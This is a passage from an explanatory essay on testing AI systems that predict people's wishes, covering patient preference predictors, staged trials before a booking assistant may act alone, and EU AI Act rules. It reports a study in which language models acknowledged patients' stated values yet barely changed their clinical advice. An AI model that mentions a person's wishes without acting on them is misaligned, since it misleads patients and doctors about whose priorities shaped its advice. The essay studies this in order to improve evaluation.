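The survey answers also may not reflect what respondents would want if they were well informed. Fewer than 8% of 70-year-olds in Switzerland survive resuscitation outside a hospital, but Meier and colleagues found that only 9.3% of respondents knew the chance was below 25%. Those who knew were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse resuscitation, after adjustment for factors such as age, education and health. In earlier experiments, most people declined resuscitation after someone explained the odds. The survey question did not mention alternatives such as comfort care, which may have made resuscitation look like the only way to avoid being abandoned.

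A model that reproduced these answers perfectly would therefore also reproduce the misunderstanding behind many of them. If Tomas had answered "yes" because he believed that most people survive, Marta would have good reason to doubt that he would want resuscitation with an 8% chance of survival.

### Why nobody can check the prediction

When Tomas's doctors have to decide, they have nothing to check a prediction of his wishes against. He can't answer, and nobody wrote down what he thought about this situation. If the doctors withhold treatment and he dies, nobody can ask him later either.

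If the doctors treat him and he recovers, Marta can ask him, but his answer may differ from the one he would have given before the stroke. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, point out that a severe illness can change what a person values. A man who has learned to live with a disability may be glad that the doctors ignored a wish he really had.

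Checking only the survivors also gives a misleading estimate of a model's accuracy. Suppose a model predicts that 60 of 100 patients would want treatment and 40 would not, and the doctors follow every prediction. All 40 untreated patients die. Of the 60 treated patients, 20 recover enough to answer, and 18 of them approve. The model appears to be 90% accurate, but nobody has checked any of the 40 predictions that led to deaths, where an error means that someone who wanted to live has died.

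Researchers therefore have to ask people in advance about situations they are not in. The review *End-of-Life Care Preferences of Older Patients with Multimorbidity* found that most older patients with several illnesses would accept treatments such as resuscitation or a breathing machine in their current state of health, but fewer would accept them in imagined states such as terminal illness or dependency. This may be because those states are worse, or because people underestimate how well they would adapt to them. These surveys can't separate the two explanations.

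People's wishes also change over time. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks, starting with 82 participants. Five of the six preferences it tracked, such as staying comfortable or independent, were stable in at least 80% of participants. The sixth, the importance of extending life, was stable in only 61%. Tomas's treatment depends most directly on that preference.

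*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites an earlier review of such studies, which found that most patients' wishes were stable but about 30% of patients changed theirs unpredictably. If 30% of patients had reversed a yes-or-no answer by the time of the decision, even a perfect record of their earlier answers would match the current wishes of only 70% of them.

Percentages like these depend on how researchers count changes, so they don't translate directly into a limit on accuracy. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, a more recent review, counts a patient as unstable if their wishes changed at least once during a study. If a patient has a 10% chance of changing their answer between one interview and the next, the same patient has a 19% chance of being counted as unstable in a study with three interviews and a 41% chance in a study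 with six. The evidence also comes mostly from white older people living at home in North America or Europe, as *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* reports, so it may not apply to other groups.

### Testing on people who can still answer

Earp and colleagues accept that nobody can fully solve this problem. The best available substitute, in their view, is to give people who can still decide for themselves carefully described scenarios, and compare their answers with the predictions of relatives and models. For a predictor that might one day advise Tomas's doctors, a careful test could have these steps:

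1. Recruit older people together with the relative who would speak for them, and include enough people from cultural and religious groups whose wishes often differ from the majority's.
2. For each scenario, explain the chance of survival, the likely state of health afterwards and the alternatives. Then record which treatment the person wants.
3. Have the relative and each model predict the answers without seeing them. Add a model that uses only demographics and a guess that gives everybody the most common answer.
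4. Ask the same people again after a few weeks and after any serious illness, to find out how often they agree with themselves.
5. Report wrong predictions of "yes" and wrong predictions of "no" separately, because unwanted treatment and an unwanted death are different harms.

Earp and colleagues suggest also testing predictions on people who are close to losing the capacity to decide. Researchers would make predictions from data collected earlier, compare them with what these patients say shortly before losing capacity, and question the patients again if they recover. This test would be closer to the situation in which the predictions would be used, but such patients are hard to recruit and the ones who recover are not typical.

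Even a good result wouldn't show how the model compares with relatives in a real emergency. Study participants and their relatives are calm and have time to think. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that surrogates do worse in an emergency, when they are grieving and have to take in complicated medical facts. If so, a model that only matches relatives in a study might predict better than they do in a hospital. The study also wouldn't show whether Marta would make a better decision after seeing the model's prediction. Testing that would require giving predictions to some surrogates and not to others.

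A model that is accurate for a whole sample may still predict poorly for minorities. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) warns that medical records often document the wishes of marginalised patients poorly. In the United States, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, which reflects both historical mistrust and cultural differences. A model trained mostly on white patients could therefore predict too often that patients in these groups would refuse resuscitation. Correcting the model with past orders is also risky, because an order can record what a hospital did without showing what the patient wanted.

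### The dispute over personal predictors

The proposal for a P4 drew fifteen replies in one journal alone. Some critics demand certainty that the prediction matches the patient's wishes. Earp and colleagues answer that no surrogate can offer this, and that a predictor should be judged against the relatives who decide now. They expect the strongest case for a P4 to be substantially better accuracy. But they argue that even a P4 no more accurate than relatives could give a faster answer, take some of the burden off families, and help patients who have nobody to speak for them.

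This standard is reasonable for a tool that only advises, but too weak for one that can overrule the family. Suppose Marta and a P4 are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. They will agree in 58% of cases and be right in 84% of those, so their agreement is useful to the doctors. In the other 42% of cases, each will be right half the time, so the doctors would have no accuracy-based reason to prefer the P4's answer to hers. In practice, both will probably be wrong about the same unusual patients, so they would be right less than 84% of the time when they agree. Biller-Andorno and colleagues, quoted by Earp and colleagues, also say a P4 should be demonstrably better than surrogates if it is to question their judgement.

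There is little direct evidence of how accurate a P4 would be. Earp and colleagues had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype when they published their reply in April 2026. The National University of Singapore's project page, *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, reports that an early prototype agreed with participants 86.7% of the time. How impressive that is depends on how often guessing the most common answer would have been right, and on whether participants answered before seeing the system's suggestion.

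Both sides also cite the simulations of 1,000 people, which they describe as 84% or 85% accurate. That figure is normalised accuracy, and the digital twins got about 69% of answers right. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (Cheng) reports that GPT-4 predicted 70.5% of treatment choices, but the patients were synthetic. A follow-up, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues), notes that it remains unclear whether such models can predict the choices of individuals who differ from one another.

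Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that better accuracy would not justify using P4s. If Tomas wrote about his wishes in an email, his family should read the email, with its date and context. If he never wrote anything relevant, a P4 can only rely on what it has learned about people in general, though its answer will sound like Tomas. Marchegiani therefore proposes a system that searches a patient's records and shows the relevant passages word for word, sorted into those for and against the treatment.

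The argument works best for explicit statements. In an example from Earp and colleagues, a P4 supports its prediction with a 1990 email in which a man wrote that he would never want to live like a friend's father, who could not communicate after a stroke. Marta would learn more from that email than from the prediction. But evidence can also consist of many weak clues, such as how Tomas dealt with earlier illnesses and what he said about independence. A model might weigh these better than a tired relative reading 40 passages. The test on competent people could check this by giving some relatives the passages and others the prediction.

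A search system also needs testing, because it can mislead the family even if every quotation is genuine. For example, it might find three remarks in favour of treatment and miss the one against it.

The objection about autonomy applies even to a predictor that is always right. Funer and Hempeler compare a prediction with an advance directive, in which a person decides about their future care. Doctors respect that decision partly because the person made it, whereas a prediction is only evidence of what the person would have decided. Funer and Hempeler therefore want developers to put at least as much effort into helping people write directives as into building predictors. They accept that predictors may be useful for patients who never wrote a directive, so their view of Tomas's case is close to that of Earp and colleagues.

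*Patient preference predictors revisited* argues that existing predictors ignore the setting, the timing and the patient's relationships, and that this is the main barrier to using them in clinics. In the first days after a severe brain injury, for example, doctors know little about the likely outcome, so a prediction based on a fixed scenario may not fit the decision being made at the bedside.

Patients' views on using a predictor should count for a lot, but the evidence about them is limited. According to Funer and Hempeler, Rid and Wendler reported that many patients would endorse adding a predictor to the decision process. Patients who endorse it as an aid may not want it to replace their family. Surrogates often describe stress, guilt and doubt about whether they chose correctly, which suggests that some would welcome help. Others might find it harder to decide against a machine's advice,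 and commentators disagree about whether a predictor would lighten surrogates' burden. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest letting people state in advance whether they would rather have a chosen relative or a predictor decide.

Another suggestion, by Ballantyne and Style, is for software to predict a person's wishes while they are still well and draft a directive, which the person then corrects and signs. This could ease both the validation problem and the worry about autonomy. Tomas would have made the decision himself, and his corrections would have shown where the model was wrong. The main risk is that people leave the draft as it is because changing it takes effort. Developers could check for this by having some people answer the directive's questions before seeing the draft.

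### Whether the advice follows the wish

A correct prediction helps Tomas only if it affects his treatment. People don't always follow a patient's wishes even when they know them. In the experiment by Nicholas and colleagues, 27.5% of respondents recommended comfort care for patients with dementia who had asked for life-extending treatment in an advance directive.

Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, ran a similar test on language models that advise doctors. Four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, received two cases based on real patients' notes, one about cancer and one about chest discomfort. Basu added one of twelve statements of what the patient wanted, such as quality of life over length of life or the opposite, and left the statement out of a control version. Each model recommended a treatment and rated how aggressive its recommendation was, from 1 to 5.

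To measure how much a statement changed the advice, Basu divided the change in this rating by the largest possible change:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{|a_{\text{with statement}} - a_{\text{control}}|}{4}$$

All four models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their average sensitivity was only 0.13 to 0.27, or about half a point to one point on the scale. (The paper also describes this as 3% to 7% of the maximum, but its own formula gives 13% to 27%.) For the eight statements that should have pushed the advice in a clear direction, the advice moved that way 62.5% to 100% of the time, depending on the model.

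Without a patient's statement, GPT-5.2 rated its advice at 3.5 on average, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro rated theirs at 2.0. This 1.5-point difference is larger than the average effect of a patient's statement on any of the models. A hospital's choice of model could therefore influence the advice more than the patient's wishes do.

The study used only two cases and ran each version once, and the ratings came from the models themselves, which may not use the scale in the same way. Some statements, such as those about autonomy, need not make treatment more or less aggressive, so a low average is not always a fault. Still, the study found that a model can mention a patient's wishes without changing its advice much, which is a good reason to judge the model by what it recommends rather than by whether it mentions those wishes.

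Basu also tried six ways of instructing GPT-5.2 to take more account of the patient. Having it score each treatment option against several criteria raised the share of changes in the right direction from 50% to 62.5%, though this increase could be due to chance. Telling it to list the patient's values first slightly reduced its sensitivity.

Before a hospital uses such a model for patients like Tomas, testers could give it the same case twice, once with a prediction that the patient would want treatment and once with a prediction that he would refuse. Doctors who don't know which prediction the model received could then judge whether its recommendation changed enough. Testers would have to repeat this whenever the hospital updates the model. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tested 12 models on 50 clinical cases in January and a newer OpenAI model on the same cases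 in July. It concludes that a model's profile of values applies only to the version tested.

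## What to require before the agent may act alone

Tomas's doctors can't ask him what he wants, but most of an agent's predictions are about people who can answer. Developers can therefore collect evidence in stages and give the agent more authority only after it passes each stage. For Marta's assistant, that authority would mean accepting a paid flight change of up to $400 without asking her.

| Stage | What it shows | What should stop progress | What it misses |
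|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the criterion and the tolerable error rate | What counts as a mistake and how many are too many | Nobody can say what a mistake costs or who bears it | Whether the agent meets the standard |
| 2. Test on held-out people | Whether predictions work for strangers | No clear gain over a simple baseline | Live cases |
| 3. Silent running | What the agent would do in live cases | Too many errors, overall or in a vulnerable group | The effects of acting |
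| 4. The agent proposes, the person confirms | Whether people want the proposals and notice bad ones | People asked beforehand often choose something else | What happens when nobody checks |
| 5. Randomised comparison with asking | Whether acting alone leaves people better off | Losses no lower than with asking | Rare events and slow changes |
| 6. Reversible actions with random audits | Whether the results last | More errors than the limit allows | Harm that people never notice |

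Simulated users can expose faults before the second stage, but they can't replace the people in it, even if experts rate the simulated conversations. Experts rated such conversations for a customer-service agent in *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026).

### How many cases without an error

The act-or-ask threshold determines the tolerable error rate. If an unwanted ticket is 100 times as bad as a question, buying without asking is better only when fewer than 1% of purchases are unwanted. A purchase counts as an error if the traveller later says the assistant should have asked first.

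Suppose the true error rate is exactly 1%. The probability of seeing no errors in $n$ independent cases is $0.99^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, testers need enough cases to make such a lucky result at most 5% likely:

$$0.99^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

That takes 299 cases without an error. If an unwanted ticket is 1,000 times as bad as a question, the limit is 0.1% and the testers need 2,995 such cases.

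An offer counts only if the assistant would have bought the ticket. If its prediction passes the threshold for 40% of offers, it takes about 750 offers to get 299 would-be purchases.

A good agent can easily fail this test. If its true error rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without an error. Testers can plan a larger test that allows some errors, such as one error in 473 cases or two in 628, but they have to choose the plan in advance. If they start with 299 cases and extend the test to 473 after finding one error, an agent with an error rate of exactly 1% passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

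People's mistakes in answering also limit what a test can show. If travellers accidentally give the wrong answer in 1% of cases, even a perfect assistant has only a 5% chance of showing no errors in 299 cases. Testers can ask again about each apparent error, but they should also ask again about a random sample of apparent successes. Otherwise, they correct only the mistakes that count against the assistant.

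### Several cases from one person

The calculation assumes independent cases, but ten purchases for Marta are not independent. If the assistant wrongly believes that she never minds missing lunch, it will probably make the same mistake repeatedly. The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, measures how much more alike one person's cases are than cases from different people. It is 0 if they are no more alike and 1 if a person's cases all turn out the same way. With $m$ cases from each person, the required number of cases grows by a factor of about

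$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With ten cases from each traveller and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the number of cases required is multiplied by 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 299 cases rise to 1,107, which requires 111 travellers. For an error rate below 0.1%, the 2,995 cases rise to 11,082, which requires 1,109 travellers.

The factor is an approximation, and here it slightly overstates the number of travellers needed. An exact calculation shows that a test that finds no errors needs at most 93 travellers with ten cases each, no matter how errors cluster.

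Recruiting more people usually helps more than collecting more cases from the same people, because at this correlation no traveller counts for more than 3.3 independent cases. With 100 cases each, the factor is 30.7, so testers would need 9,180 cases to reduce the number of travellers from 111 to 92. If testers have no estimate of the correlation, they can use one case from each of 299 people.

### Silent running

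In silent running, the agent works on live cases without the power to act. It records what it would have done while the person decides as usual. For the airline's offer at 2:10, the record would contain the information the assistant had, its 90% prediction and the action it would have taken, which is to ask the traveller, because 90% is below the 99% threshold. The developers keep the same version of the model throughout the trial. They lock each entry before the traveller decides, so nobody can change it afterwards.

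Stored data can make an agent look better than it is. Suppose Marta added "Lunch, J." to her calendar on Wednesday. A test that uses old records to replay a decision from Tuesday might include that entry and credit the assistant with noticing a lunch that wasn't on the calendar yet. A silent trial avoids this error. It also includes the airline's misleading emails, missing data and duplicate offers as often as they really occur.

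Marta's own decision is an imperfect criterion. Because she is presenting until 3:30, she may let the offer lapse even though she wants it, and the record would then wrongly count the assistant's choice to buy as an error. Testers should ask her that evening what she would have wanted, without revealing what the assistant would have done.

A silent trial of expensive but infrequent actions can take a long time. If each traveller gets five offers a year and the assistant would buy two of them, the factor for repeated cases is 1.3 and the testers need 389 purchases, which means following 195 travellers for a year. A music app could collect as many cases in an afternoon, which is one reason developers have much better evidence about songs than about flights.

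### Why approvals overstate agreement

In the next stage, the assistant shows Marta its proposal and she approves or rejects it. The approval rate will usually be higher than the assistant's accuracy, because approving takes one tap, while rejecting may mean looking for another flight. People may also approve because they are busy or because they assume that the assistant has compared the options carefully.

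Developers can measure this by asking a random share of travellers to choose before they see the assistant's proposal. These travellers get the same facts about the offer but no recommendation. The assistant has already recorded its proposal, so the developers can check whether it matches the traveller's choice.

Suppose 500 travellers see the assistant's proposal immediately and 450 (90%) approve it. Another 200 choose before seeing the proposal, and 156 (78%) pick what the assistant was going to propose. The approval rate is then 12 percentage points higher than the rate of independent agreement, with a margin of error of about 6 points.

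The difference also shows how well approval works as a safeguard. About 22% of travellers would have chosen something else if asked first, but only 10% reject the proposal. The assistant therefore looks 90% accurate from its approvals when it is right for about 78% of travellers. If everyone who independently wants the proposed action also approves it, confirmation stops fewer than half of the assistant's mistakes.

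Some of these people may have changed their minds for good reasons. For example, the assistant may have found that the later flight arrives after the last train. To check whether the proposals helped, developers can show the proposal to the 200 travellers after they answer, record who switches, and ask everyone two weeks after the trip whether they got what they wanted. If those who switched are as satisfied as those who chose the flight before seeing the proposal, the proposals probably gave useful advice. The number who switch will somewhat understate the proposal's influence, because people like to stand by an answer they have already given.

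### Too many questions

Asking for approval too often can make it worthless, because someone who gets 20 requests a day will read the last one less carefully than the first. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, cite a study of hospital warnings about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in which even a few wrong warnings could cause alert fatigue among clinicians. They describe the evidence on overloaded decision makers as mixed, since other researchers found that such people can rely too much on recommendations. Marta could miss offers she wants by ignoring requests, or pay for flights she doesn't want by approving everything.

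An assistant that asks less often could therefore make fewer unwanted purchases. Suppose it prepares 1,000 purchases and 120 are wrong, but only two of those are among the 400 it is most certain about. If it asks about all 1,000 and its tired users catch 60% of the mistakes, 48 unwanted purchases go through. If it asks only about the other 600 and users catch 80% of the 118 mistakes there, about 24 go through, which makes about 26 with the two it didn't ask about.

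This is a good argument for letting the assistant act alone in those 400 cases, but only if testers have shown that so few of them are wrong. It depends just as much on the catch rates, which are invented here. Developers can estimate the real rates by adding a few deliberately wrong proposals, as in the tests of cognitive load, and cancelling any that people approve. If people catch hardly any, the developers should hold the agent to the standard for acting alone, because the approvals provide almost no protection.

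Developers can also reduce the number of questions without giving the agent more authority. The agent can combine small questions into one message, wait until a meeting ends when the deadline allows, and stop proposing things that the person regularly rejects.

### Comparing the agent with simply asking

The developers then run an experiment in which the agent acts alone for the first time. They randomly assign travellers to an assistant that buys without asking when its prediction is above the threshold, or to one that always asks. In both groups they count unwanted purchases, missed offers, interruptions and complaints, and combine the counts using the weights they fixed at the start. Participants have to consent, and the developers should refund every unwanted ticket.

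Showing that acting alone causes less loss than asking takes more cases than showing that errors are below 1%. Suppose asking causes a loss of 1 each time, and the assistant's purchases cause an average loss of 0.5 because one in 200 causes a loss of 100. Because large losses are so rare, the average varies a lot from sample to sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, the developers need about 1,560 independent purchases by the assistant. Around eight of them will be unwanted, so refunds at $400 each would cost about $3,200. A refund can't make up for a missed lunch with J., which is a reason to start with changes that do less harm when they are wrong.

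Even a very large experiment can leave the cause of a difference unclear. *A bank tested AI customer twins for marketing* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a September 2026 working paper by researchers at the consultancy Oliver Wyman and Columbia Business School. The working paper's two field experiments covered about 330,000 bank customers and compared the bank's usual messages with messages personalised using digital twins. The researchers built the twins from account and spending data and used them to help choose how to present offers of credit cards and payroll transfers. The bank's existing models helped select the customers.

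The twins' group took up 6% more credit cards and 25% more payroll transfers. These are relative increases, so if 1% of customers normally transferred their payroll, 1.25% would do so with the twins. The result for credit cards was only marginally significant.

The larger problem is that customers in the twins' group also received more varied messages. Variety alone might have caused some or all of the increase, and the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the twins' predictions. Doubling the number of customers would only have measured the combined effect more precisely. A third group could have received equally varied messages chosen without the twins, or chosen using the twin of a different customer. If that group had responded just as well, the bank would have learned that the twins' knowledge of individual customers added nothing. Nordqvist also points out that Oliver Wyman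 funded the research and employs the first 12 authors.

Take-up also doesn't show whether customers were later glad they accepted, so an experiment on Marta's assistant should measure this. It should also include a comparison group whose assistant buys equally often but follows a simple rule, such as accepting any direct flight under $200. Otherwise, a good result might only show that travellers like being asked fewer questions.

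A trial's design can also affect how people respond to an agent's advice. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge saw a computer's risk score for defendants with even case numbers but not for those with odd ones. The usual analysis assumes that seeing the score in one case doesn't affect the judge's decisions in other cases. Raji and Liu doubt this, because a judge who gets the score only half the time might ignore it to treat defendants consistently.

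In their model, the probability that a judge follows a recommendation they disagree with is

$$J = b + a z$$

where $z$ is the share of earlier cases that came with a recommendation, $b$ is the judge's basic willingness to follow one and $a$ measures the effect of seeing them more often. With $b = a = 0.4$, the judge follows 60% of such recommendations if half the cases have one, and 80% if all do. Suppose that a judge who always followed the recommendations would set cash bail in 20 percentage points more cases. The half-and-half trial then measures an increase of 12 points, although using the score in every case would produce an increase of 16.

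A trial that shows the score in only half the cases can also overestimate its effect, if judges respond less as the number of high-risk warnings grows. In a third version of the model, judges lose trust as they see more wrong predictions, so results with one prediction algorithm may not apply to a more accurate one.

Raji and Liu applied their models to the data from Wisconsin, replacing the one real judge with several simulated ones. Depending on who saw the score and how often, the estimated effect changed by up to ten times for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. Formulas determined how the simulated judges behaved, so these results show only how much the design could matter.

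For Marta's assistant, assigning each traveller to one group is safer than letting the assistant act on some of a traveller's offers and ask about others. A traveller who gets proposals only half the time may never learn when to trust them. The number and accuracy of proposals should also match those in the product the developer plans to release.

### Reversible actions and random audits

If the comparison goes well, the agent can start acting alone for ordinary users, but only where they can undo the result easily and for free. For Marta, this could mean refundable tickets, with a message telling her about the purchase and a button to cancel it. The developer still can't treat silence as approval, so it picks some purchases at random and has people ask the travellers whether the assistant should have gone ahead.

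If the assistant makes 10,000 bookings a week, auditing 3% of them gives about 300 answers, provided nearly everyone in the sample responds. At an error rate of 1%, about three will be errors. An alarm set at seven or more errors a week will then go off by chance in about 3% of weeks. If the error rate rises to 3%, it will go off in about 80% of weeks, so a problem of that size will rarely last a month unnoticed.

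To keep collecting choices that people make for themselves, the developer can also have the assistant leave the decision to the traveller in perhaps 2% of the cases where it would have bought a ticket, again chosen at random. In those cases, the assistant records its prediction without showing it to the traveller.

Permission to act alone should cover only the version of the agent and the type of action that passed. The agent should return to silent running if it gets a new language model, a higher spending limit or a new kind of purchase, or if Marta's life changes, such as when she starts a new job. Good results with refundable tickets don't justify buying non-refundable ones, because people may be more relaxed about a purchase they know they can cancel.

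### When there will never be enough cases

Even a test with thousands of people can include too few from some groups to show much about them. Suppose travellers who pay for themselves account for one in ten purchases. If a sample of 299 purchases includes 30 of theirs and none is an error, testers can conclude with 95% confidence only that the error rate for this group is below 9.5%. To show that it is below 1%, they need 299 error-free cases from this group alone. For ten such groups, they need 528 error-free cases from each to have 95% confidence in all the results together.

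That is impossible for a small enough group. If only 60 of the assistant's users travel with a ventilator, testers can't find 299 independent cases among them. Rare events cause the same difficulty. If one trip in 10,000 is to visit a parent who has just had a stroke, testers would need about three million trips to find 299 of them. Marta might normally refuse to pay $400 for a direct flight but accept immediately if she is on her way to Tomas.

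Combining the group with similar people can help only if they are similar in the ways that matter for this decision, and nobody can check that without data. When the evidence will never be sufficient, developers have three options.

The first option is to ask the person, which is usually best when they can answer in time. The agent has to recognise that a situation is unfamiliar, which its user model may not detect, so simple rules are more reliable. The assistant could always ask about trips Marta booked less than a day before departure, destinations she has never visited and bookings that include medical equipment.

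Another option is to limit the action to what the evidence supports. If the lowest limit testers can establish for the error rate is 9.5%, acting is sure to be better than asking only when a mistake is at most about ten times as bad as a question. That evidence may be enough to let the assistant choose a seat that Marta can change for free. The assistant could also hold the fare until evening, if the airline allows it, or forward the offer to someone Marta has named.

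If asking is impossible and every useful action could cause serious harm, developers should not deploy the agent for that decision. The airline's offer will still lapse, and someone will still have to decide about Tomas's treatment. But the people who decide will at least know that they are responsible, and they can consider facts that no test included.

### What the law and developers require

The European Union's AI Act requires some of these tests, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 9*, an online copy of the Act's rules on risk management, providers must test such systems before putting them on the market. They must define the measures and "probabilistic thresholds" before testing, as in the first stage of the procedure, and may also test in real-world conditions. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which providers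 must state in the instructions for use. Neither article sets a numerical limit, so each provider still has to justify its own.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to August 2, 2028 for those that are part of regulated products. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly. If a system is intended for use by public authorities, its provider and the authority have until August 2, 2030 to comply.

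These rules will not cover many personal agents. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists the areas in which stand-alone systems count as high-risk, including employment, education, access to essential services and the justice system. Booking flights is not among them, so Marta's assistant could probably spend her money without passing any test under Article 9. The later date might apply to a program that predicts Tomas's treatment wishes if it counts as a medical device.

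The limits on inferring emotions are stricter. Since February 2, 2025, the Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the 2026 changes did not suspend the existing prohibitions. National authorities gained enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, but in practice enforcement depends on whether each country has set up its authority, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains.

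This prohibition matters for user models because the Act's introductory text lists satisfaction as an emotion. An employer whose software estimates from employees' faces or voices how satisfied they are with an AI agent would probably be breaking the law. The European Commission interprets the ban as covering inferences from biometric data, so software that reads only the words of an email is probably exempt. The introductory text excludes fatigue from emotions, but it is less clear how the ban applies to a headset that measures cognitive load, particularly if its estimate partly reflects frustration. Outside work and education, emotion recognition is generally legal but high-risk, so the testing duties will apply from December 2027.

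Developers also set their own rules. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. Under the Spec, models should serve what people value, within the company's limits and subject to human oversight, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of those values. OpenAI says it made the change because more capable models need judgement when instructions don't cover a situation.

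For a user model, this implies that explicit instructions normally outrank predictions. If Marta has told the assistant never to buy non-refundable tickets, a predicted 99.5% chance that she would like this one doesn't justify buying it. If she has said nothing about fares, the assistant needs a prediction, and the tests determine whether it may act on that prediction or has to ask. An instruction such as "book whatever you think I'd like" lets the assistant use its judgement but isn't evidence that its judgement is good.
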